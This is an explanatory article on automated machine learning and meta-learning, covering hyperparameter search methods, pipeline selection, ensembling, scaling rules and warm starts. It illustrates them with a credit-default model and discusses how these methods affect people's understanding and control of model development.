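# Automated machine learning and meta-learning, and what they mean for human oversight of model development

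## What has to be decided when a machine learning model is built?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of following one written by a programmer. Someone still has to decide what the rule should predict, which examples to learn from, what form the rule may take and how to tell a good rule from a bad one. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes some of these choices in place of an expert. Meta-learning uses experience from earlier learning tasks to make later ones faster or better. Both let programs make decisions that people used to make, which can affect how well people understand and control the resulting models.

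A lender that wants to predict loan defaults, for example, starts with a table that has one row per loan and one column per fact, such as the amount, the borrower's income, the number of credit accounts and, for old loans, how the loan ended. Training produces a rule that estimates a new applicant's probability of default from that applicant's row. Researchers often study this problem using public data from LendingClub, an American platform where individuals lent to each other, and Home Credit, a consumer lender.

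### Eight decisions about one loan model

The first decision is the model's goal. In credit scoring, this means defining "default", which has no single meaning. For the bank model in *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), a loan was bad if the borrower fell 60 or more days behind within 18 months of taking it out. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses LendingClub loans and separates those "Fully Paid" from those "Charged Off", meaning that the lender gave up on the debt. A borrower who fell 70 days behind in the tenth month and later repaid everything is bad under the bank's definition but good under the LendingClub split.

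Then someone chooses the data. The LendingClub table in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) has about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016. It includes only loans that were issued, so it has no repayment records for applicants the platform rejected, and someone has to judge whether lending patterns from those years still hold. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) counts 307,511 rows and 120 variables in the Home Credit table, where 8.1% of the loans defaulted.

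Real tables have missing values, so cleaning comes next. In the LendingClub data, the column for the borrower's number of mortgage accounts is empty in a little over 9% of rows. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* fills each gap with the average for borrowers who had a similar total number of credit lines. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) deletes the rows where that column is incomplete. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), which uses the Home Credit data, puts −1 in the empty cells on the reasoning that a gap is itself informative. A missing entry for the age of a car, for example, suggests that the applicant has no car. All three choices are defensible, and each gives the learning algorithm a different table.

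Features are the columns the model uses, and choosing them means both adding and removing columns. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* uses more than 50 derived features, such as the ratio of credit to income. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* removes five columns, including the borrower's address, partly because the address introduces geographic bias. Another reason to remove a column is leakage, which means that the column contains information the lender would not have when making the decision. A model trained on such a column looks excellent in testing but performs worse once the bank uses it.

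The model type is the form the rule may take. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) compares two common types. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The choice of model type also affects how much data cleaning is needed. The boosted-tree software in that study accepts empty cells, which makes much of the cleaning unnecessary.

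Every type of model has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before or outside training. They differ from parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights in logistic regression. The hyperparameters for the boosted trees in *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* included a learning rate of 0.02 (how much each new tree may change the prediction), a limit of 34 leaves per tree, and the share of rows and columns that the software samples as it builds the trees (85%). A complete set of hyperparameter values is called a configuration.

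The next decision is how to measure success. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when defaults are rare. On the Home Credit table, a rule that never predicts a default is right 91.9% of the time but useless. Lenders therefore look at measures such as recall, the share of actual defaulters that the model catches, or the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly picked defaulter as riskier than a randomly picked borrower who repaid. No statistic can determine how many good customers a bank should refuse to avoid one bad loan. The law can also narrow the choice. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* first estimates the best score its bank model could achieve, then constrains the model to meet fair credit reporting requirements.

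The last decisions concern the model's release. Someone sets the predicted probability of default above which the bank refuses a loan, decides whether a loan officer may overrule the model, and plans when to check or retrain it.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model can do well on the loans it was trained on by fitting quirks that other loans don't share. Its builders therefore divide the table into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the parameters and the validation set, which is held back from training, to compare configurations. The error on the validation set is called the validation error. Picking the best of many configurations on the same validation loans favors those that happened to suit these particular loans, so the chosen configuration's validation error tends to be lower than its error on new loans. The builders make their final estimate of the error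 on a test set that played no part in any choice.

The separation between training and test data has to cover cleaning as well. If a gap is filled with an average taken from the whole table, a little information about the test loans leaks into training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* computed all such values from the training data alone and then applied them to the rest.

When data are scarce, builders often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part held back each time, and average the errors on the held-back parts. This gives a steadier estimate of the model's error but requires five training runs instead of one.

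### Tuning as a formula

Choosing hyperparameters by trial is called tuning, and it has a compact mathematical form. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, define it as the search for the configuration whose trained model has the lowest error on the validation set. Where training itself means minimizing a loss (a number that measures how badly the model fits), the problem has two levels:

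$$\lambda^* \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} E_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a configuration and $\Lambda$ is the search space, the set of configurations the search may consider. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss, and $E_{\text{val}}$ is the validation error. The right-hand expression is the inner loop, which trains a model with one configuration. The left-hand expression is the outer loop, which compares the trained models on the validation set and keeps the configuration with the lowest validation error.

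Suppose the bank tries three strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights in a logistic regression small. It trains one model at each of the strengths 0.01, 1 and 100, and finds validation errors of 0.21, 0.18 and 0.24. The outer loop returns 1, the strength with the lowest error. The inner loop had set that model's weights without using the validation loans.

Franceschi and colleagues explain why $\theta$ and $\lambda$ need separate loops rather than a single joint minimization of the training loss. For logistic regression, that loss is the average misfit plus $\lambda$ times the size of the weights. The size of the weights is never negative, so lowering $\lambda$ can only lower the total. A joint minimization would therefore pick the smallest permitted $\lambda$ whatever the data, weakening as far as possible the penalty meant to stop the model from fitting accidents in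 the data.

The nested structure makes the search slow, because each value of $E_{\text{val}}$ requires a complete training run. Franceschi and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, takes more than two hours to train on a small standard image collection with a rented cloud machine. Five hyperparameters with ten candidate values each make 100,000 configurations, which would take almost 23 years on one machine at two hours each. Practical methods must therefore choose a few configurations to try. Even when the search goes well, the formula does not guarantee a good model. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the formula's limits that training rarely reaches an exact minimum and that repeated use of the same validation data can cause overfitting.

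The formula also takes the search space $\Lambda$ as given, although the choice of $\Lambda$ can greatly affect the result. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative. They tuned seven hyperparameters of a plain logistic regression, four of which governed how the text became features, a step that others had fixed in advance. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, the much more elaborate models that led the field at the time. The tuned model did this well partly because the researchers chose to include feature extraction in the search space.

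### What AutoML and meta-learning take over

AutoML automates the outer loop and adds more choices to it. According to *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026), the field develops methods that use search to select the elements of a machine learning pipeline (the chain of steps from raw table to prediction), while users supply the measure to optimize. The search can also include the model type. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) did this by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree in which other hyperparameters depend on that choice. For example, the number of leaves matters only after the program has picked boosted trees.

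Meta-learning changes what the outer loop runs over. In ordinary training a model improves as it sees more loans. In meta-learning, the learning procedure improves as it meets more tasks, where a task might be one country's credit cards or another's car loans. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write it with the same two levels, now summed over $M$ tasks:

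$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega), \omega, D_i^{\text{val}}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{task}}\big(\theta, \omega, D_i^{\text{train}}\big).$$

$D_i^{\text{train}}$ and $D_i^{\text{val}}$ are the training and validation data of task $i$, and $\omega$ is what the system carries over from task to task about how to learn. It can be a learning rate, the starting values of the parameters, or the loss that the inner loop minimizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same structure, with an inner loop over the examples of one task and an outer loop over the set of tasks.

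With $M = 1$ and $\omega$ a set of hyperparameters, this is the tuning formula again, so the two fields overlap and researchers disagree about the border. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025) lists meta-learning as one of the methods of AutoML. Hospedales and colleagues accept that meta-learning can count as a specialization of AutoML, but they count hyperparameter tuning as meta-learning only where the system optimizes an explicit outer objective from end to end, and they exclude random search. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, argues that true meta-learning requires a program that can rewrite its own learning algorithm in any computable way, so adjusting hyperparameters falls far short. For most practical purposes, it is enough to ask where the experience comes from. A program that tunes the loan model on the bank's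 own table is doing AutoML. If it starts from the configurations that worked on thirty earlier credit tables, it is also doing meta-learning.

Neither covers all eight decisions. The usual division looks like this, though products differ in how much cleaning and feature work they attempt:

| Decision | What software usually takes over | What usually stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing | The definition of default |
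| Data | Nothing | Which loans, from which years |
| Cleaning | AutoML can choose among standard treatments | What a gap means; which treatments to allow |
| Features | AutoML can select and transform columns | Which columns are leaky or improper |
| Model type | AutoML searches; meta-learning can recommend from past tasks | The list of candidates |
| Hyperparameters | AutoML searches; meta-learning can supply starting values | The search space and the budget |
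| Measure of success | The calculation | Which measure, and any constraints |
| Release | Packaging of the finished model | Refusal threshold, checks, retraining |

The right-hand column includes the decision of how to search, which a bank without AutoML would hardly notice it was making. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that people still set AutoML's own search algorithm, search space and budget, as well as the surrogate model, a low-compute statistical model that predicts how well an untried configuration will do. It adds that the tuned pipeline typically stays fixed once it is in use. If borrowers change, the search does not start again until a person schedules it.

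### Where the ideas came from

The question behind AutoML is older than the name. Rice (1975) gave it a general form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print the following year. Smith-Miles (2008), in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, phrases it as "Which algorithm is likely to perform best for my problem?" By her account, machine learning researchers recognized in the early 1990s that a program could learn the answer from records of how algorithms had performed. Schmidhuber (1987) had separately proposed a more ambitious idea in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He suggested that a system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and then improve the way it makes those improvements. He conceded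 that the computers of the day were clearly too weak to demonstrate this.

Thrun and Pratt's volume *Learning to Learn* (1998) helped to establish the term in its title. Hospedales and colleagues take an operational definition from it, under which a learner learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Present-day AutoML owes much to Auto-WEKA, which Thornton and colleagues built for people without expert knowledge, who had often picked an algorithm by reputation and left its settings at their defaults. Auto-WEKA searched over 39 classification algorithms, their hyperparameters and a range of feature-selection methods. Thornton and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets, and were surprised to find no evidence that anyone had previously posed the problem of choosing an algorithm and its hyperparameters together.

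### What human oversight means

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, were writing about AI companies that automate their own research, but their definition of oversight fits a bank just as well. People have oversight of a development process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it in order to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing work for errors. Understanding is a state and control is an act, and the definition asks for both. A manager who signs off every model unread has formal authority and very little oversight. An analyst who sees exactly what is wrong and cannot stop the release has little either. (The difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets is what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap.)

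Understanding a model in this sense includes knowing how it was built. Suppose the loan model starts refusing an unusual number of applicants who left the mortgage question blank. Someone may have coded blanks as −1, and the trees learned to treat −1 as a sign of risk. Someone may have deleted all rows with blanks, so the training data included no such applicants. Or the model may rank these applicants sensibly, but the refusal threshold is too strict. The validation error could be good in all three cases, and the parameters alone may not show which one occurred.

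Control depends on the same knowledge, because the remedy may be to recode the column, restore the rows or move the threshold, depending on the case. A bank that has just the model and its score can only withdraw the model or leave it running. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could reduce this knowledge, since researchers who no longer do the hands-on work may lose the familiarity with systems and code that they need to spot errors. This concern rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and how serious it is depends on which decisions the software has taken over and what record it leaves of them.

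## How does a program choose hyperparameters?

A tuning program runs the outer loop as a series of trials. In each trial, it picks a configuration, trains a model with it and records the validation error. Tuning methods differ mainly in how they pick the next configuration and how long they train an unpromising model before stopping.

### Grid search and random search

In grid search, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination. For the loan model, three learning rates and three limits on the number of leaves make nine trials. The trials don't depend on each other, so nine computers can run them at once. An analyst can also see from the results what happened when one setting changed and the other stayed the same. But each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials by the number of values listed for it.

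Random search picks each value at random from a range that a person sets. For a setting such as the learning rate, the program usually samples on a logarithmic scale, so values between 0.001 and 0.01 get about as many trials as values between 0.1 and 1.

Random search works better than an evenly spaced grid when only a few hyperparameters matter. Suppose the learning rate strongly affects the error and the number of leaves barely does. The nine-trial grid trains three models at each of three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine learning rates. The gap widens with more hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six hyperparameters, where a grid can test only about two values of each and random search tests 60.

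Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tested the idea on neural networks that classified small images, such as handwritten digits on cluttered backgrounds. An earlier team had tuned the same kind of network on the same eight datasets, using grids that averaged 100 trials. Random search matched or beat those grids with eight trials. To find out why, Bergstra and Bengio estimated how much each of the seven hyperparameters affected the error. Only one to four mattered on each dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important ones varied from dataset to dataset, so nobody could have designed one efficient grid for all eight datasets.

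The chance that random search succeeds is easy to calculate. If a share $v$ of the search space is good enough, then $T$ random trials hit it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-v)^T.$$

Suppose a good configuration needs two hyperparameters to fall in the right fifth of their ranges, and the others hardly matter. Then $v$ is 0.04, and 60 random trials have a 91% chance of finding a good configuration, however many irrelevant hyperparameters the search includes. If six hyperparameters must each fall in the right fifth, $v$ is 0.000064 and the chance drops to about 0.4%. Franceschi and colleagues note that the chance that a random trial succeeds shrinks exponentially with the number of hyperparameters that matter.

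Bergstra and Bengio also tuned deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, with up to 32 hyperparameters. They compared 128 random trials with an expert team's combination of hand tuning and grid search, which had averaged 41 trials. Random search found a better model on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The experts had looked at earlier results before choosing the next trial, which random search does not do. Bergstra and Bengio noted that hand tuning also gives researchers some insight into how the error depends on the settings, although the results are hard for others to reproduce.

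### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization also uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, but it does so by calculation. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes its two parts. The surrogate model predicts the error of each untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The acquisition function uses both to score how useful a trial would be. The program starts with a few configurations, often random ones, and fits the surrogate to their results. It then tries the configuration with the highest score, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate. This takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when one training run takes hours.

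The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown errors as normally distributed and assumes that similar configurations have strongly correlated errors. After a single trial without random noise, the calculation is short. Let $m$ be the error expected before any trial, $s$ the standard deviation of that expectation, $y$ the error that the trial found, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of the tried configuration and a new one. The predicted error $\mu$ of the new configuration and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

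$$\mu = m + \rho\,(y - m), \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.25, $s$ is 0.05 and the trial found an error of 0.20. A nearby configuration with a correlation of 0.9 has a predicted error of 0.205, with a standard deviation of 0.022. A distant configuration with a correlation of 0.1 has a predicted error of 0.245, with a standard deviation of almost 0.05, because the trial gives very little information about it.

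The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best error so far, counting zero whenever it fails to beat it. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, give the formula for a Gaussian process:

$$\text{EI} = \sigma\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma = \frac{E_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

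$E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest validation error so far, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. Suppose the lowest error so far is 0.20 and the program is choosing between two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted error | Standard deviation | $\gamma$ | Chance of beating 0.20 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
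| A | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 | 84% | 0.011 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.015 |

For A, the formula gives 0.01 × (1 × 0.841 + 0.242), or about 0.011. For B, it gives 0.05 × (−0.2 × 0.421 + 0.391), or about 0.015. The program therefore tries B, even though B's predicted error is higher than the lowest error found so far. A will probably bring a small gain and almost certainly not a large one. B will more likely than not bring no gain, but it could bring a large one, and trying it reduces uncertainty about that part of the search space.

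Other acquisition functions can reverse the choice. A program that maximized the chance of any improvement would pick A. So would one that accounted for training time, if B took twice as long to train. Snoek and colleagues proposed dividing expected improvement by predicted training time, and in one of their experiments this found good settings sooner even though it needed more trials.

The best-known test in "Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms" (2012) used a program to tune nine hyperparameters of an image-recognition network that an expert had already tuned carefully. The expert's settings gave a test error of 18%, and the program's gave 14.98%. The program chose a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. The procedure doesn't show why that value works better, so anyone who wants to know has to run further experiments.

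### TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES

Frazier estimates that Gaussian processes suit searches over fewer than about 20 continuous settings. They fit less naturally with choices that have no numerical order, such as the type of model.

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). TPE models which configurations tend to have low errors, rather than predicting the error of a given configuration. After 40 trials, it might label the best 15%, or six trials, as good and the remaining 34 as bad. It estimates each group's density across the search space, then draws candidates from regions where good trials are dense and picks the one with the highest ratio of good-trial density to bad-trial density.

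TPE's inventors described this as maximizing expected improvement. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) points out that in TPE's setup this amounts to maximizing the probability of improvement. TPE therefore tends to search close to configurations that have already done well. Thornton and colleagues note another limitation, which is that the original version treats many hyperparameters as independent. It could miss, for instance, that a low learning rate works well only with many trees.

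Sequential model-based algorithm configuration (SMAC) still uses a surrogate and expected improvement, but its surrogate is usually a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The average of the trees' predictions gives the predicted error, and the spread of those predictions gives the uncertainty. A tree can split on whether the model type is logistic regression as easily as on whether the learning rate is below 0.1. Thornton and colleagues explain that SMAC chooses every second configuration at random to guard against a misleading surrogate. When it uses cross-validation, SMAC tests a new configuration on one part of the data at a time and drops it as soon as it does worse than the current best.

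The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) searches without a surrogate. It draws a batch of configurations from a normal distribution, moves the center of the distribution toward the best of the batch, and stretches it in the directions that brought improvement. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports that evolutionary methods such as CMA-ES generally need thousands of trials to compete with Bayesian optimization.

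### How much better than random search?

Turner and colleagues reported on a 2020 contest in which 65 teams submitted tuning programs. The organizers ran each program for 128 trials per problem on problems the teams could not see. Of the programs, 61 beat random search. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match the winner, about 121 times as many as the winner used. Popular packages gained much less with their default settings. Random search would have needed 477 trials to match the default TPE program and 220 to match the default CMA-ES program.

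The factor of 121 can make the gain in quality look larger than it was. Random search improves slowly once it has found a decent result, so it needs far more trials to achieve even a moderate gain. On the contest's scale, where 0 is the average result of one random guess and 100 is the best known result, random search scored 75.8 and the winner scored 93.5. The organizers scored validation error, so the contest does not show how much of the gain would carry over to new data.

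The ten best entries all combined several methods. The second-place team took half its suggestions from each of two free packages, which scored 88.9 and 88.1 on their own and 92.9 together.

Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) found fewer clear differences between programs in a broader comparison, *carps*. They assembled 28 variants of tuning programs and 3,336 test problems, then ran one program from each family on small sets of problems chosen to represent the whole collection. Many of the programs did not differ significantly, though the sets contained only 9 to 50 problems, so the tests could have missed modest differences. The ranking also changed from problem to problem, and one program that was mediocre overall did very well on a particular problem. The evidence that learning from earlier trials helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one way of doing it.

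### Stopping weak candidates early

The methods described so far can waste time by fully training models that look hopeless from the start. Successive halving trains many models briefly, drops the worst and gives the survivors more training. Despite its name, the method can keep a different share than half. Suppose a fully trained neural network needs 81 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The program starts with 81 random configurations and keeps the best third after each round:

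| Round | Configurations | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 epochs if each round trains its models again from the beginning, or 297 if the program saves the models that advance and resumes their training. Training all 81 models fully would take 6,561 epochs.

The saving depends on how well early results predict final ones. A model with a low learning rate may look poor after one epoch and be the best after 81, but the program in the table would have dropped it in the first round. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting points. One run might start with 81 configurations at one epoch each, as above. Another starts with fewer configurations and gives each three epochs, and the last trains a handful for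 all 81 epochs. Hyperband draws its configurations at random, but some later methods combine its schedule with a surrogate that helps choose them.

*Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) compared Hyperband with six alternatives on boosted trees, the type of model that many lenders would use for the loan table. It used 59 datasets and gave most methods 135 trials and Hyperband a roughly equivalent amount of training. In the table below, 1 is the best score that any method reached on a dataset, and 0 is a score near the bottom of the range. The last column shows how far each method's accuracy fell below the best method's, as a relative difference averaged across the datasets.

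| Method | Score on 36 regression datasets ($R^2$) | Score on 23 classification datasets (accuracy) | Shortfall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 0.898 | 0.782 | 0.0% |
| TPE | 0.845 | 0.766 | 0.2% |
| Gaussian process | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.1% |
| Random search | 0.814 | 0.645 | 0.4% |
| Grid search | 0.664 | 0.572 | 0.7% |
| Hyperband | 0.584 | 0.502 | 0.9% |
| Default settings | 0.181 | 0.115 | 2.9% |

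(Regression here means predicting a number, and $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in that number the model explains.)

The gap between the default settings and any kind of tuning is by far the largest. SMAC beat random search on average, but by less than half a percent in classification accuracy. Koster and Sigrist suggest that Hyperband did badly because a boosted-tree model's error after a few trees can be a poor predictor of its error after many. They tested only one boosted-tree program, so their result is weak evidence about large neural networks, where stopping early can save far more computation.

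They also found no small group of hyperparameters that mattered much more than the rest. For classification, the most influential hyperparameter had only about 1.85 times the average effect of the least influential. This differs from what Bergstra and Bengio found for neural networks. It means that an analyst who tunes only two or three settings of a boosted-tree model may lose accuracy. The fixed grid in the comparison varied only four hyperparameters, which may partly explain why it did poorly. All the methods also did worse with fewer than about 100 trials.

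Programs such as SMAC and TPE concentrate their trials where earlier results were good. Koster and Sigrist therefore caution that their estimates of which settings matter describe the configurations the programs tried, not the search space as a whole. The same caution applies to anyone who reads a tuning record. For example, a bank's analyst may find 100 trials in the log but almost none in the region that a regulator asks about.

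### Changing the settings during training

With all these methods, the program chooses a model's configuration before training starts, whereas with population-based training it changes the configuration during training. The program might start training 20 neural networks in parallel, each with different random weights and hyperparameters. Every few epochs it compares their validation scores and replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each network near the bottom with copies of those from a network near the top. It then slightly changes the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and all 20 networks continue training.

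The copy includes the weights, so the replacement continues from the better network's progress. With 20 machines, the whole search takes roughly as long as training one network. The copied weights have to fit the network that receives them, so settings that change the network's shape, such as the number of layers, are hard to tune this way.

The result is a schedule of hyperparameters. The winning network's learning rate might have been 0.1 for the first ten epochs, then 0.08, then 0.096. A schedule can work better than any fixed value, because large steps often help early in training and small ones later. However, comparing networks frequently can favor settings that bring quick improvements. The developers would also need to record the full history of copies and changes. The final learning rate would not be enough to reproduce the network, because its weights may have passed through several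 earlier networks with different settings.

### Choosing and combining whole pipelines

Auto-WEKA's method of treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter leads to a formula much like the one for ordinary tuning. Suppose there are $K$ algorithms $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(K)}$, and algorithm $j$ has its own search space $\Lambda^{(j)}$. With cross-validation over $k$ parts of the data, the program looks for

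$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{j \le K,\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on part $i$ after training on the other parts. Thornton and colleagues named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH.

The simplest solution would be to tune every algorithm separately and compare the best results. With Auto-WEKA's 39 algorithms and 100 trials each, that would take 3,900 trials. A joint search over algorithms and their settings can move away from an algorithm after a few bad results and use the trials on others. But it may abandon a good algorithm whose first few configurations were poor, especially if the algorithm has many settings. In Auto-WEKA, logistic regression has one hyperparameter and the support vector machine,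 another common classifier, has ten. Thornton and colleagues used SMAC and TPE because both can ignore the settings of algorithms that a configuration does not use. The joint search often beat standard ways of choosing and tuning a model, especially on large datasets.

A search also produces many trained models besides the best one. Ensembling combines the predictions of several models, which helps when they make different mistakes. If two models have errors of equal variance with correlation $\rho$, and neither is systematically too high or too low, the average of their predictions has an error variance of $(1+\rho)/2$ times the original. Averaging therefore cuts the variance by a quarter when the correlation is 0.5 and not at all when it is 1.

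AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML system from Amazon, relies more on ensembling than on tuning. For tables, it typically trains a preset list of model types, including several kinds of boosted trees and neural networks, with largely preset hyperparameters. At its higher quality settings, it divides the training data into parts and trains several copies of each model, holding back a different part for each copy. The predictions for the held-back rows become extra columns for a second layer of models, a technique called stacking. On the loan data, a second-layer model might learn to give more weight to the neural network for borrowers with short credit histories. AutoGluon uses held-back rows because a model's predictions for its own training rows would be misleadingly accurate, and the second layer would give them too much weight.

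Finally, AutoGluon computes a weighted average. It starts with the model that has the lowest validation error and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the average, including models it has already added. If it adds a boosted-tree model six times, a neural network three times and a random forest once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bank then can't understand the result by inspecting a single configuration, because each prediction depends on several models, perhaps in several layers.

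### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Even 20 training runs are too many when one run occupies thousands of processors for weeks. Developers of large language models therefore often tune a small model and use the results to work out the large model's settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the hope behind this method, which is that developers can deduce those settings without running a search on the large model.

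Copying settings from one network to another can fail because the best learning rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. A training step changes all of the unit's incoming weights, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. A learning rate that suits a narrow layer can therefore change a wide layer's output far too much.

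Yang and colleagues introduced the maximal update parametrization (μP) in 2021 to correct for this. Their 2022 paper *Tensor Programs V* set out how to use it to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. μP changes the size of the starting weights and the learning rate as the network grows. With Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, the learning rate for the hidden layers is

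$$\eta(d) = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{d},$$

where $d$ is the width and $\eta_{\text{base}}$ is a constant that the developer finds by tuning the small model. If the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.008, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), this scaling keeps the size of each update stable relative to the size of the weights, however wide the network becomes.

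The method has worked well as models get wider. *μpscaling small models* (2026) applied it to small language models that had been trained and then doubled in width, with widths ranging from 128 to 2,048. The best settings generally stayed the same across widths. Those models are far narrower than the largest commercial ones.

Besides being wider, a large model usually has more layers than a small one, trains on more text and processes more examples per step. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) gives rules for adjusting the settings when each of these changes, and shows that the best settings for a short training run do not carry over unchanged to a long one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent findings that μP helps mainly in the early stages of training. To extend the benefit, developers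 also have to adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step.

Theory covers only part of this practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths. The proof applies to linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. Researchers have extended μP to other architectures and training algorithms one at a time. A developer who trains a large model once has no other full-size run to compare it with, so the justification for the chosen settings depends on the small model's results and on a scaling rule that may not have been tested at that size.

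## How can experience from earlier tasks be reused?

Meta-learning carries experience from one task to another, whereas a scaling rule such as μP carries settings from a small model to a larger one that does the same task. A bank that has built thirty credit models could reuse a list of the configurations that worked, or a set of starting weights. It could also use a learned rule for changing the weights during training, or a network that makes predictions for a new table of data with no further training. With either of these last two, people design much less of the learning procedure.

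### Starting the search from similar datasets

A warm start begins Bayesian optimization with configurations that worked on earlier datasets instead of the usual random ones. The program chooses which earlier datasets to copy from by comparing meta-features, which are measurable properties of a whole dataset.

*Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* lists seven categories of meta-features. The simplest are counts, such as the number of rows and columns. Statistical meta-features describe the columns, such as how skewed the incomes are. Information-theoretic ones measure uncertainty. In the Home Credit table, where 8.1% of loans defaulted, the outcome column has an entropy of 0.41 bits, against 1 bit for an even split. Model-based meta-features come from a model fitted to the data, such as the depth of a decision tree. The other three categories are forms of landmarking,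 which means running fast, simple algorithms and recording their scores on all the rows, their scores on a small sample, or how they compare with each other.

The first version of Auto-sklearn, an open-source AutoML system, used meta-features to find the past datasets most similar to the new one. It then started Bayesian optimization from the pipelines that had done best on those datasets. If the bank's loan table most resembled a table of car loans and a table of credit cards, the search would first try the best pipelines from those two.

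A program can also train a model on the records of past runs. The system in *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* predicts how well each pairing of a preprocessing method and a classifier will do on a new dataset. Its 13 preprocessing methods and 16 classifiers make 208 pairs. One version searches only the 5% of pairs predicted to do best, which is about ten. This cut the running time of random search by 89% with little effect on predictive performance.

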